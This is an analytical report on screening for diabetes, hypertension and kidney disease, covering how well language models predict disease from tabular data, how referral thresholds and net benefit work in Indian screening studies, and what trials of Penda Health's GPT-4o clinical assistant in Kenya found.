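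In their main experiments, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 a full table of labelled examples in one message and did not let it run code. It scored 0.42 over 11 datasets, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best of eight standard methods. Its accuracy fell as they added columns, while the accuracy of every standard method held steady or rose. With 16 or more columns, it was usually no better than guessing the most common class.

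These columns were random mixtures of the original ones, so their names had no meaning and the LLM could not draw on medical knowledge. The experiment therefore tested only learning from examples. Its result fits the CKD studies, in which fewer inputs helped most models and extra examples left Qwen-3's ranking unchanged. This suggests that an LLM contributes to screening mostly through what it learned before it was given the patients' data. An LLM that can run code could fit a logistic regression to the examples, but the predictions would then come from the regression.

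In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 without task-specific training predicted outcomes from hospital measurements better than smaller LLMs but much less well than neural networks built for such data. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that LLMs estimated how long cancer patients would live about as accurately as conventional models but were worse at ranking patients by risk.

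*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) tested whether Gemini and GPT models could identify which of 30 patients had heart disease. Without examples, both found 14 of the 15 who did, but Gemini flagged 25 patients in total and GPT flagged 23. Giving Gemini five examples reduced its false alarms from 11 to 5 and its correct flags from 14 to 11, another case in which examples moved the cut-off. With so few patients, the accuracies without examples, 60% for Gemini and 67% for GPT, could each be off by more than 15 points.

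The closest test to questionnaire screening comes from a Chinese university. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used students' answers to other psychological questionnaires to predict who would screen positive for depression. At a cut-off of 50%, the best GPT and Gemini prompts scored 0.73 on macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies people with and without the condition, compared with 0.67 for XGBoost. Choosing XGBoost's cut-off on a separate group of students raised its score to 0.74. XGBoost also had the lowest Brier scores, which measure the error in predicted probabilities.

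Yang and colleagues then sent the same records to the LLMs more than once. The GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 23.6% of students, and Gemini for 1.5%. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not clearly solve the problem for GPT. A points score gives the same total every time for the same record, but a health worker who repeats an LLM screening and gets a different answer cannot tell which one to use.

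It may also be harder to read a probability from a single token with newer models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and by the time they reach "0" or "1" that reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the final probability may be close to 0% or 100% for nearly everyone. Some companies do not let users see token probabilities, though *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) lists OpenAI and DeepSeek among those that do.

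Language is another gap in the evidence. The published CKD prompts are in English, and the researchers had already reduced the Mirzapur survey to short English categories such as "Anemia: Yes". Their results are therefore little guide to how an LLM would handle a patient's own answers in Bengali. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that LLMs answered medical questions well in several languages but were consistently overconfident, and that token probabilities predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence. A model can learn the answers to such questions from text, but it can only estimate whether a particular woman in Mirzapur has early kidney disease, and must do so from data on people like her.

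## From a risk score to a decision

A points score, a trained model and a language model all produce a number, and a health worker has to use it to decide whether to refer someone for a test. The threshold is the score or risk at which a person gets a referral. A lower threshold finds more of the people who are ill but also sends more healthy people for a test. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a false alarm, and on the number of tests available, so it can't be chosen from accuracy figures alone.

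### What a threshold weighs

Suppose that testing a person with undiagnosed diabetes brings a benefit B, because treatment starts earlier. Testing a person without it has a cost C, such as a strip and a lost day's wages. For someone with a risk p, the expected benefit of a test is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The test is worth doing when the benefit is larger than the cost, which means:

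p / (1 − p) > C / B

The threshold probability is the risk at which the two sides are equal. If missing a case is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, C/B is 1/9 and the threshold probability is 10%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, express the threshold as the largest number of people a doctor would test to find one case. A maximum of ten people corresponds to a threshold of 10%, and twenty to 5%. The language-model studies of kidney disease flagged people above 50%, which treats a missed case and an unnecessary test as equally bad.

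The threshold also depends on what happens after the diagnosis. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, only people with a heart attack risk above 10% gain more than they lose. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%. By the same reasoning, a clinic with no medicine has little reason to look for new patients at any threshold.

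A threshold probability works only if the predicted risks are accurate. A model trained on balanced data, like the Ghana diabetes model, could predict a 10% risk for a person whose true risk is 1.2%, so a clinic using a 10% threshold would refer far more people than it intended.

### The Jodhpur scores in 1,000 adults

In the Jodhpur study of the Indian Diabetes Risk Score (IDRS) and the Community-Based Assessment Checklist (CBAC), 9.2% of participants had undiagnosed diabetes, or 92 in every 1,000. The first three rows of the table apply the results of Gupta and colleagues to 1,000 such adults, leaving out the few who missed their second test.

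| First test | People flagged | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDRS of 60 or more | 469 | 62 | 30 | 407 | 13% |
| CBAC above 4 | 293 | 36 | 56 | 257 | 12% |
| Finger-prick for everyone, study's own figures | 218 | 92 | 0 | 126 | 42% |
| Finger-prick for everyone, simulated accuracy | 280 | 58 | 34 | 222 | 21% |

The results in the third row are unrealistically good because the study counted everyone with a low first reading as healthy, so the finger-prick could not miss a case. The fourth row uses figures from *The Health System and Population Health Implications of Large-Scale Diabetes Screening* (Basu, Millett and colleagues, 2015), which simulated screening across India. It estimated that a finger-prick at any time of day, with a cut-off of about 110 mg/dL, has a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 75.5%. On those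 figures, it finds slightly fewer cases than IDRS but raises little more than half as many false alarms.

IDRS could also have a different cut-off. The next table divides the same 1,000 adults by score.

| IDRS | People | With diabetes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 242 | 34 | 14% |
| 60 | 227 | 28 | 12% |
| 50 | 230 | 20 | 9% |
| Below 50 | 301 | 10 | 3% |

A programme willing to do at most ten tests to find an extra case should test only people who score 60 or more, and one willing to do twenty should also test people who score 50. Below 50, each extra case takes about 30 tests. Gupta and colleagues found that cut-offs of 50 and 60 had the same sum of sensitivity and specificity, because people who score exactly 50 have about the same risk as the average participant. The sum therefore cannot help a clinic choose between them, although a cut-off of 50 sends 699 people for a test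 and a cut-off of 60 sends 469.

If a clinic has only 300 strips for these 1,000 adults, the number of strips determines the threshold. Testing the 242 people who score above 60 and 58 of those who score exactly 60 would find about 41 cases, compared with 28 if staff chose 300 people at random.

Official documents in India differ on the CBAC threshold. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Community Based Assessment Checklist (CBAC) Form for Early Detection of NCDs* gives people priority for the weekly clinic day if they score above 4, but the ministry's *NP-NCD Operational Guidelines* already classify a score of 4 as high risk. The 52-year-old shopkeeper gets 2 points for age, 1 for her waist and 1 for inactivity. If she uses no tobacco or alcohol and has no family history of the listed diseases, her total is exactly 4, so her priority depends on which document the health worker follows.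 In Jodhpur, counting a score of 4 as positive would raise the number of people flagged per 1,000 from 293 to 532, and the number of cases found from 36 to 61.

### Net benefit

Net benefit combines cases found and false alarms in one figure, using the threshold probability p to weigh them:

net benefit = (cases found / people screened) − (false alarms / people screened) × p / (1 − p)

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a case. For IDRS of 60 or more in Jodhpur, the net benefit is 62/1,000 − 407/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.017. This is equivalent to finding 17 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. CBAC above 4 scores 0.007. Sending everyone straight for a fasting test scores −0.009, which is worse than testing nobody, which scores 0.

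Whether to use the IDRS questionnaire depends on the threshold, which reflects how many unnecessary tests a programme would accept to avoid missing one case. Compared with sending everyone for the fasting test, IDRS misses 30 cases and avoids 501 unnecessary tests, or about 17 for each missed case. A programme that considers a missed case worse than 17 unnecessary tests should skip the questionnaire and test everyone.

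Giving everyone a finger-prick test, and a fasting test only to those who test positive, has a net benefit of 0.033 on the simulated figures, about twice that of IDRS. This doesn't count the expense or burden of the finger-pricks. To include them, Vickers and colleagues would subtract a "test harm", which is 1 divided by the number of people a clinic would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. The finger-prick strategy still has a higher net benefit than IDRS if that number is above about 60.

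Vickers and colleagues argue that a clinic should choose the option with the higher net benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, as someone going home would take the bus with the shorter average journey. IDRS's lead over CBAC in Jodhpur is uncertain, but it also has fewer questions, so a clinic looking only for diabetes has no reason to prefer CBAC.

### A higher cut-off for blood pressure

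A pilot in Rajasthan illustrates how much can depend on a threshold. In *A pilot study to evaluate home-based screening for the common non-communicable diseases* (Basu, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019), ten community health workers visited homes in 20 villages and screened 6,985 people aged 30 to 60. If a first blood-pressure reading was above 140/90 mmHg, the worker took another after 15 minutes and kept the lower one. The workers referred 2,275 people (32.6%) with a high result, all to the same primary health centre, where a medical officer measured their blood pressure again.

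| Upper reading at home | People referred | Attended the health centre | High blood pressure confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–159 | 1,998 | 1,243 | 449 (36.1%) |
| 160 or more | 277 | 232 | 175 (75.4%) |
| All referrals | 2,275 | 1,475 | 624 (42.3%) |

Basu, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that programmes consider a blood pressure threshold of 160/90 mmHg for referral. This would have cut referrals to 4.0% of the people screened and raised the positive predictive value from 42.3% to 75.4%. It would also have missed 449 of the 624 confirmed cases, or 72%. If the people who did not attend had high blood pressure as often as those who did, the share missed would be about 78%.

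Among the people the higher threshold leaves out, fewer than three had to attend for each confirmed case. Not referring them makes sense only if a missed case is less than twice as bad as an unnecessary visit, or if the health centre cannot see so many people. The arguments for the higher threshold are that people with readings of 140–159 are in less danger than those above 160, and that a programme that returns regularly, unlike a single round of screening, would have another chance to find them.

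The glucose results follow the same pattern. The workers referred everyone with a finger-prick reading of 140 mg/dL or more, and the health centre confirmed diabetes in 144 of the 412 who attended (35.0%). With a cut-off of 200 mg/dL, the share confirmed would have been 80.8%, but only 42 of the 144 cases would have been referred. Some of the other 102 may not have met the WHO definition of diabetes, because the health centre accepted a reading above 140 mg/dL after a meal as proof.

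### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, only people who test positive on a cheap first test get a more expensive second one, and only those positive on both go further. The second test cannot find anyone the first missed, so adding it can only lower sensitivity. If the errors of the two tests are independent, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. In the simulation of Basu, Millett and colleagues, IDRS has a sensitivity of 50.8% and a false-alarm rate of 36.0%. Assuming independence, following it with a finger-prick test would give a sensitivity of about 32% (0.508 × 0.626) and a false-alarm rate of about 9% (0.360 × 0.245).

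Data from Brazil show a similar loss. *Optimizing strategies to identify high risk of developing type 2 diabetes* followed adults for an average of 7.4 years to see who developed diabetes. A fasting glucose above 100 mg/dL labelled 40.6% as high risk and identified 76.6% of the future cases. Testing glucose only in people who screened positive on an American questionnaire reduced the share labelled high risk to 12.2% and the share of future cases identified to 33%.

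*Cost-effectiveness of implementing risk-based cardiovascular disease (CVD) management* models the same design for heart disease in India. The programme first uses the WHO chart without laboratory values, then uses the laboratory version only for people whose risk is above 9%. In the northern Indian comparison of the two charts, this approach would have required 62 sets of blood tests instead of 1,018, but would have missed nearly half of the people at high risk on the laboratory chart.

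In *Early Type 2 diabetes risk prediction using explainable machine learning*, Majyambere, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) propose a longer sequence for Rwanda. A community health worker would enter a person's symptoms, such as thirst and frequent urination, into a phone app. If a first model predicted a high risk from these symptoms, a second would use age, sex, waist, BMI and blood pressure. People at high risk on both models would have a finger-prick glucose test, and those with high glucose would go to a health centre for an HbA1c test.

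Using the symptom model first is a problem because diabetes often causes no symptoms early on. People with diabetes but no symptoms, whom screening most needs to find, could be screened out at this step and wait 12 months for another check. Majyambere and colleagues trained the symptom model on a public file of 520 people, 62% of whom had diabetes, and the second model on 270,943 Rwandan records. They did not test the two models in sequence on the same people, so it is unknown how many cases the whole process would find.

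The second model's results are also hard to believe. Majyambere and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.14%, but only 2.2% of the Rwandan records are cases, so a model that flagged nobody would be 97.8% accurate. The sensitivity of 98.5% and specificity of 96.97% reported for their model are far better than other tools have achieved with similar inputs. At a prevalence of 2.2%, they would give a positive predictive value of about 42%, but the reported value is 79.7%.

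The figures are consistent with each other only if about 11% of the test records were cases, although Majyambere and colleagues say they did not balance the test data. One of their example patients has a blood pressure of 145.66/105.76, but blood pressure cuffs give whole numbers. The test data may therefore include synthetic patients, which would make the model look better than it is.

A model can also be used after a blood test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a machine learning-augmented algorithm for diabetes screening*, studied 8,425 adults in Hubei, China, all of whom took a glucose tolerance test. Of those with diabetes, 41% had a normal fasting glucose. In the cheapest design, everyone had a fasting test, and a model then used the result and questionnaire answers to decide which people with a normal value should also take the tolerance test. This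 design cost less per person screened than starting with the questionnaire model, and found more cases for the same cost.

### What it costs to test everyone

Basu, Millett and colleagues compared giving everyone a finger-prick test with screening by questionnaire, using IDRS and two other Indian questionnaires. The simulated programme sent everyone with a positive result for a laboratory glucose test.

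| First test | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per case found | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi score (includes measured blood pressure) | 72.8% | 58.0% | 5.8 | US$13.01 |
| IDRS | 50.8% | 64.0% | 7.1 | US$15.25 |
| Ramachandran score | 64.9% | 47.1% | 8.2 | US$17.06 |
| Finger-prick | 62.6% | 75.5% | 3.9 | US$5.28 |

The questionnaires cost less to give than the finger-prick test, but their extra false alarms led to so many laboratory tests that each case cost more to find. IDRS found half of the cases by referring 37% of people, whereas random referral would need to refer half of the people to find as many. Basu, Millett and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing its sensitivity as no better than chance.

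This result differs from the Chennai estimate, in which IDRS makes each case cheaper to find, because the simulation uses the questionnaire to replace the finger-prick and goes straight to the expensive laboratory test. In the Chennai estimate, the questionnaire reduces the number of people who need a cheap glucose test.

Measured costs suggest that this second saving is small in India. *Cost of screening, out-of-pocket expenditure & quality of life* (Brar, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) studied the national programme in one district each of Haryana and Tamil Nadu. Screening for diabetes cost an average of 38.4 rupees (US$0.55) per person, but 92 rupees in Haryana and 22 in Tamil Nadu, partly because wages differed. Screening for high blood pressure alone cost 16.2 rupees and screening for both diseases cost 45.2, so adding a finger-prick when a worker is already measuring blood pressure costs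 about 29 rupees (US$0.42).

At that price, using IDRS first in the Jodhpur example would avoid 531 finger-pricks and save about 15,400 rupees, but it would miss 30 cases. Finding those cases by testing everyone would cost about 510 rupees (US$7) each, or about US$12 if the finger-prick is as accurate as in the simulation. These figures leave out the fasting tests and the time a worker needs to ask 1,000 people the questions and measure their waists, which would reduce the saving.

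A questionnaire is easier to justify where tests are expensive. *Glycated haemoglobin versus fasting plasma glucose for type 2 diabetes* estimated that, in a hospital outpatient department in Uganda, a fasting glucose test cost US$8.39 and an HbA1c test US$6.48, including costs beyond the health system. If the Jodhpur figures applied there, finding each of those 30 extra cases with fasting tests would cost nearly US$150.

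A more accurate model can reduce the number of confirmatory tests. Liu and colleagues compared a machine-learning model that uses 20 inputs with a Chinese points score that uses six. At the same sensitivity of 72%, 50% of people needed a glucose tolerance test with the model, compared with 58% with the points score. Fewer tests lowered the cost per person screened from 34.98 yuan with the points score to 30.41 yuan with the model. These costs exclude the staff time needed to collect the 14 extra inputs.

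### The argument for questionnaire screening

The case for questionnaire screening depends on five claims: undetected disease does harm, clinics cannot test everyone, the score selects people for testing better than age alone does, the people it flags get tested, and those with a confirmed diagnosis get treated. If any of these is false, even an accurate questionnaire can fail to make anyone healthier.

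Undetected diabetes damages eyes, kidneys and nerves, but it is less certain that finding it earlier through screening prevents much of this damage. Basu, Millett and colleagues point out that screening in high-income countries has not clearly reduced deaths, blindness or kidney failure. They estimated that, even with full treatment, only 6.8% of the people diagnosed by an Indian programme would avoid a complication over 20 years.

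One reply is that screening adds less in high-income countries, where clinics already find most cases. Kaur, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effectiveness of population-based screening for diabetes and hypertension in India*, modelled annual screening for both diseases from age 30 to 65. In the model, screening brought diagnosis forward by 4.4 years and reduced kidney failure by 19.3%, but reduced strokes by only 4.4% and heart attacks by 2.1%. Both models base their complication risks partly on a British study, so neither is direct evidence of benefit in India.

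The claim that clinics cannot test everyone is weak for diabetes in India, where the national programme has screened 323.6 million people for the disease, according to government figures reported in NewsX's *88 mn women screened for cervical cancer under national programme*. Under the programme's guidelines, CBAC is "not a point of elimination", and health workers refer everyone aged 30 or older for screening whatever their score. In Rwanda, the diabetes labels came from glucose tests, so community health workers had presumably already tested the people whose records were used to train a model meant to reduce testing. The claim is stronger where glucose strips are scarce, as in Nepal, and strongest for chronic kidney disease.

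Age alone may select people almost as well as a score. In the Rajasthan home-screening pilot, people aged 40 or older made up 44% of those whose disease status the researchers could classify, and 72% of those with diabetes. In Jodhpur, in the same state, an IDRS of 60 or more flagged 47% of people, including 67% of the cases. *Need for HTA supported risk factor screening for hypertension and diabetes* cites an evaluation in Bhutan that found screening people who were overweight or over 40 was good value compared with no screening.

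The two Rajasthan studies are not directly comparable, because the pilot used a looser definition of diabetes and apparently included people who had already been diagnosed. The score does contain information beyond age. By the Chennai coefficients, a person with a very large waist and two parents with diabetes has about five times the odds of diabetes of someone the same age with neither. But few people have both, and only testing the two rules on the same people would show how much the extra questions add.

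Many people with a positive result never have the confirmatory test. In the pilot, 35% of those referred for high blood pressure and 21% of those referred for high glucose did not go to the health centre. If 21% of the people IDRS flagged in Jodhpur stayed away, the number of cases found would fall from 62 to 49. Workers who carry a glucometer can avoid part of this loss by testing people at once, but if they have enough strips, they also have less need for a questionnaire.

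The economics of screening depend most on treatment after diagnosis. Kaur and colleagues considered a programme good value if each quality-adjusted life year gained, a measure of both length and quality of life, cost no more than India's annual economic output per person. At the time, about 4% of patients with diabetes or high blood pressure received care at local primary health facilities, and no frequency of screening met that standard. If these facilities treated 20% of newly diagnosed patients without complications, screening every three or five years would meet it, and at 70%, annual screening would save money. The model kept the total share of patients in treatment constant, so the improvement came from moving them to cheaper care. Under the existing pattern of care, changing the screening blood test did not make any programme good value.

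## Language-model assistants in clinics

A screening score helps a health worker decide whether to order a test. Some clinics in Africa now use a language model as a broader assistant that checks visit notes and comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Unlike the language models that classify questionnaire records, it works from whatever the health worker has written, and the health worker can ignore its comments. Most patients in the studies of these assistants had infections or other short-term complaints, so chronic disease was only a small part of what the studies measured.

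### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant that Penda built into its electronic medical record.

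The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time an officer fills in a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model first released in 2024. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes Kenyan treatment guidelines and gives examples of small and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

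A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow alert appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still keep the original plan. If the officer changes the record, the software sends it to the model again.

Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. To speed up replies, Penda also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models and rewrote its software until a reply took less than three seconds on average.

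The threshold for a red alert involves the same trade-off as a screening cut-off. If there are too many alerts, officers learn to ignore them. Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert, but relaxed the rules on incomplete patient histories because early versions raised alerts over missing details that its officers do not normally record.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits to 57 officers who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

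OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, as judges. They read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results come from the period after 1 March, by which time officers had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published reductions.

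| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) | 4% |

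Using the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and about one treatment error in every 14, but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool.

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. (For officers without the tool, the software recorded alerts without showing them.) Penda then appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The 16% and 13% reductions in errors therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and this campaign.

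Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it cannot easily explain the result.

A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only what the officers wrote. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A physician reading a note cannot tell whether the officer never asked about a symptom or asked and did not record the answer. Ratings improved most for history-taking, where a fuller note alone is most likely to raise the rating.

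Patients did not report a clear benefit. In phone calls eight days after the visit, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care. They did so less often when the physicians judged that they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they left with the medicine they wanted.

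The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool against an outcome that mattered more to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

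The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned visit to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, then judged each reported event.

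Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. It was 1.08 from the raw counts and 0.77 after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

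Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the two figures point in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that the two groups worked in different places, because random assignment did not balance them within each clinic. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures even if the tool helps.

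An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool lowers the risk of failure by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted result in the real trial compares officers within the same clinic, so it is a better guide than the raw percentages.

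The adjusted figure still rests on only 196 treatment failures, about two per officer, which the statistical model used to separate the tool's effect from differences between 16 clinics and 103 officers. The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent confirmations. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. Only about 100 treatments failed in each group, so a few failures among the missing patients could change the result noticeably.

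Earlier use of the tool may have hidden part of its effect. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, and Penda had offered a previous version since 2024, so many officers in the group without the tool had probably already used it. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check returned a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. If officers kept these habits when working without the tool, the two groups would differ less.

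### Why a decisive trial needs so many patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. For a smaller effect, the number of patients needed rises steeply:

patients per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the tool. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. The table applies the formula to three outcomes.

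| Effect to detect | Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| Odds of treatment failure 23% lower | 2.0% | 1.55% | 27,000 |
| Odds of hospital admission or death 23% lower | 0.37% | 0.28% | 144,000 |

Real trials need more patients than this, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and some drop out. Agweyu and colleagues therefore set a target of 9,000 patients instead of 4,600.

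Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports an estimate of about 139,000 patients from Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who works at PATH. The article applies the estimate to treatment failure, but the third row of the table suggests that it refers to hospital admission and death, for which Agweyu and colleagues also give a figure of more than 100,000. Confirming the effect on treatment failure would probably take about 40,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for similar results among patients of the same officer.

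Enrolling 139,000 patients at Penda would take more than three years at the pace of the 2025 trial, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. GPT-4o was already far behind the best models when the results appeared, and would be long out of date by the end of such a trial.

### High blood pressure and diabetes in the trial

The trial also recorded how officers managed two chronic diseases among its 5,800 or so adult patients.

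| Step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) |
| Classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) |
| Tested for diabetes, of those at risk | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |
| Started treatment, of those diagnosed with diabetes | 25 of 33 (76%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

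None of these steps improved with the tool. The differences for high blood pressure were small enough to be due to chance. The difference in the share classed as at risk of diabetes was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98), but it was one of many secondary results, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognize patients who already had diabetes, which moved those patients out of the at-risk group. This shift would have to account for about 135 patients. The numbers of patients diagnosed with diabetes, 33 and 32, show no such shift, although they may include only new cases.

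The low rate of testing matters more than the difference between the groups. Officers classed 3,025 people as at risk of diabetes and tested 166 of them. If only 2% of the other 2,859 had diabetes, officers missed 57 cases, nearly as many as the 65 they diagnosed. A shortage of tests probably does not explain this, because Korom and colleagues describe laboratories at the clinics. The result fits the survey finding that only 37% of high-risk adults in 44 LMICs had ever had a glucose test. A more accurate risk score would have changed little in these clinics, because officers had already identified the people at risk but rarely tested them.

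The design of AI Consult may explain why it did not raise the testing rate. Penda reserved red alerts for urgent safety problems, and a missing glucose test in someone who came with a cough is not urgent. Penda also adjusted the prompt so that the model would not ask for details its officers do not routinely collect. This avoids irritating alerts, but a clinic that does not routinely ask about family history would not be reminded to.

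The trial is also a weak test of chronic care. Only 136 of its 9,347 analysed patients were over 55, and it excluded planned wellness visits. The 2025 study left out patients in Penda's own blood pressure programme. Fourteen days is too short to show what happens to someone whose diabetes an officer finds or misses.

### How safe the alerts are and how often officers follow them

The panel of Kenyan physicians in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so and 40 as neutral. They judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, a total of 4.2%.

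Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Since the panel found more than nine in ten alerts safe, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to fully follow good advice. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time but rarely wrong.

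The 2025 study gives some evidence on problems that the model missed, because the physicians also rated visits that ended with a green tick. A review of red alerts alone cannot reveal those problems.

| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, last response red | Visits with an error, last response yellow | Visits with an error, last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
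| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the model had marked green, meaning fine. Treatment errors were twice as common in red visits, so the colour was informative, but an officer who relied on green would often be wrong. The colour gave no information about errors in ordering tests. This is a serious weakness for chronic disease, where the usual mistake is to leave out a test.

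Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, seven in the group with the tool and five in the group without it. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three reports from the tool group, the model did not suggest a safer alternative, for example when an officer prescribed an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy.

One patient died in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the silent version of the software recorded several red alerts that the officer could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. However, red alerts did not always appear on the screen that early in the study, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

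The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If the tool caused one extra death in every 5,000 visits, for example, the trial would probably have included one such death or none.

### Harmful advice in the earlier version

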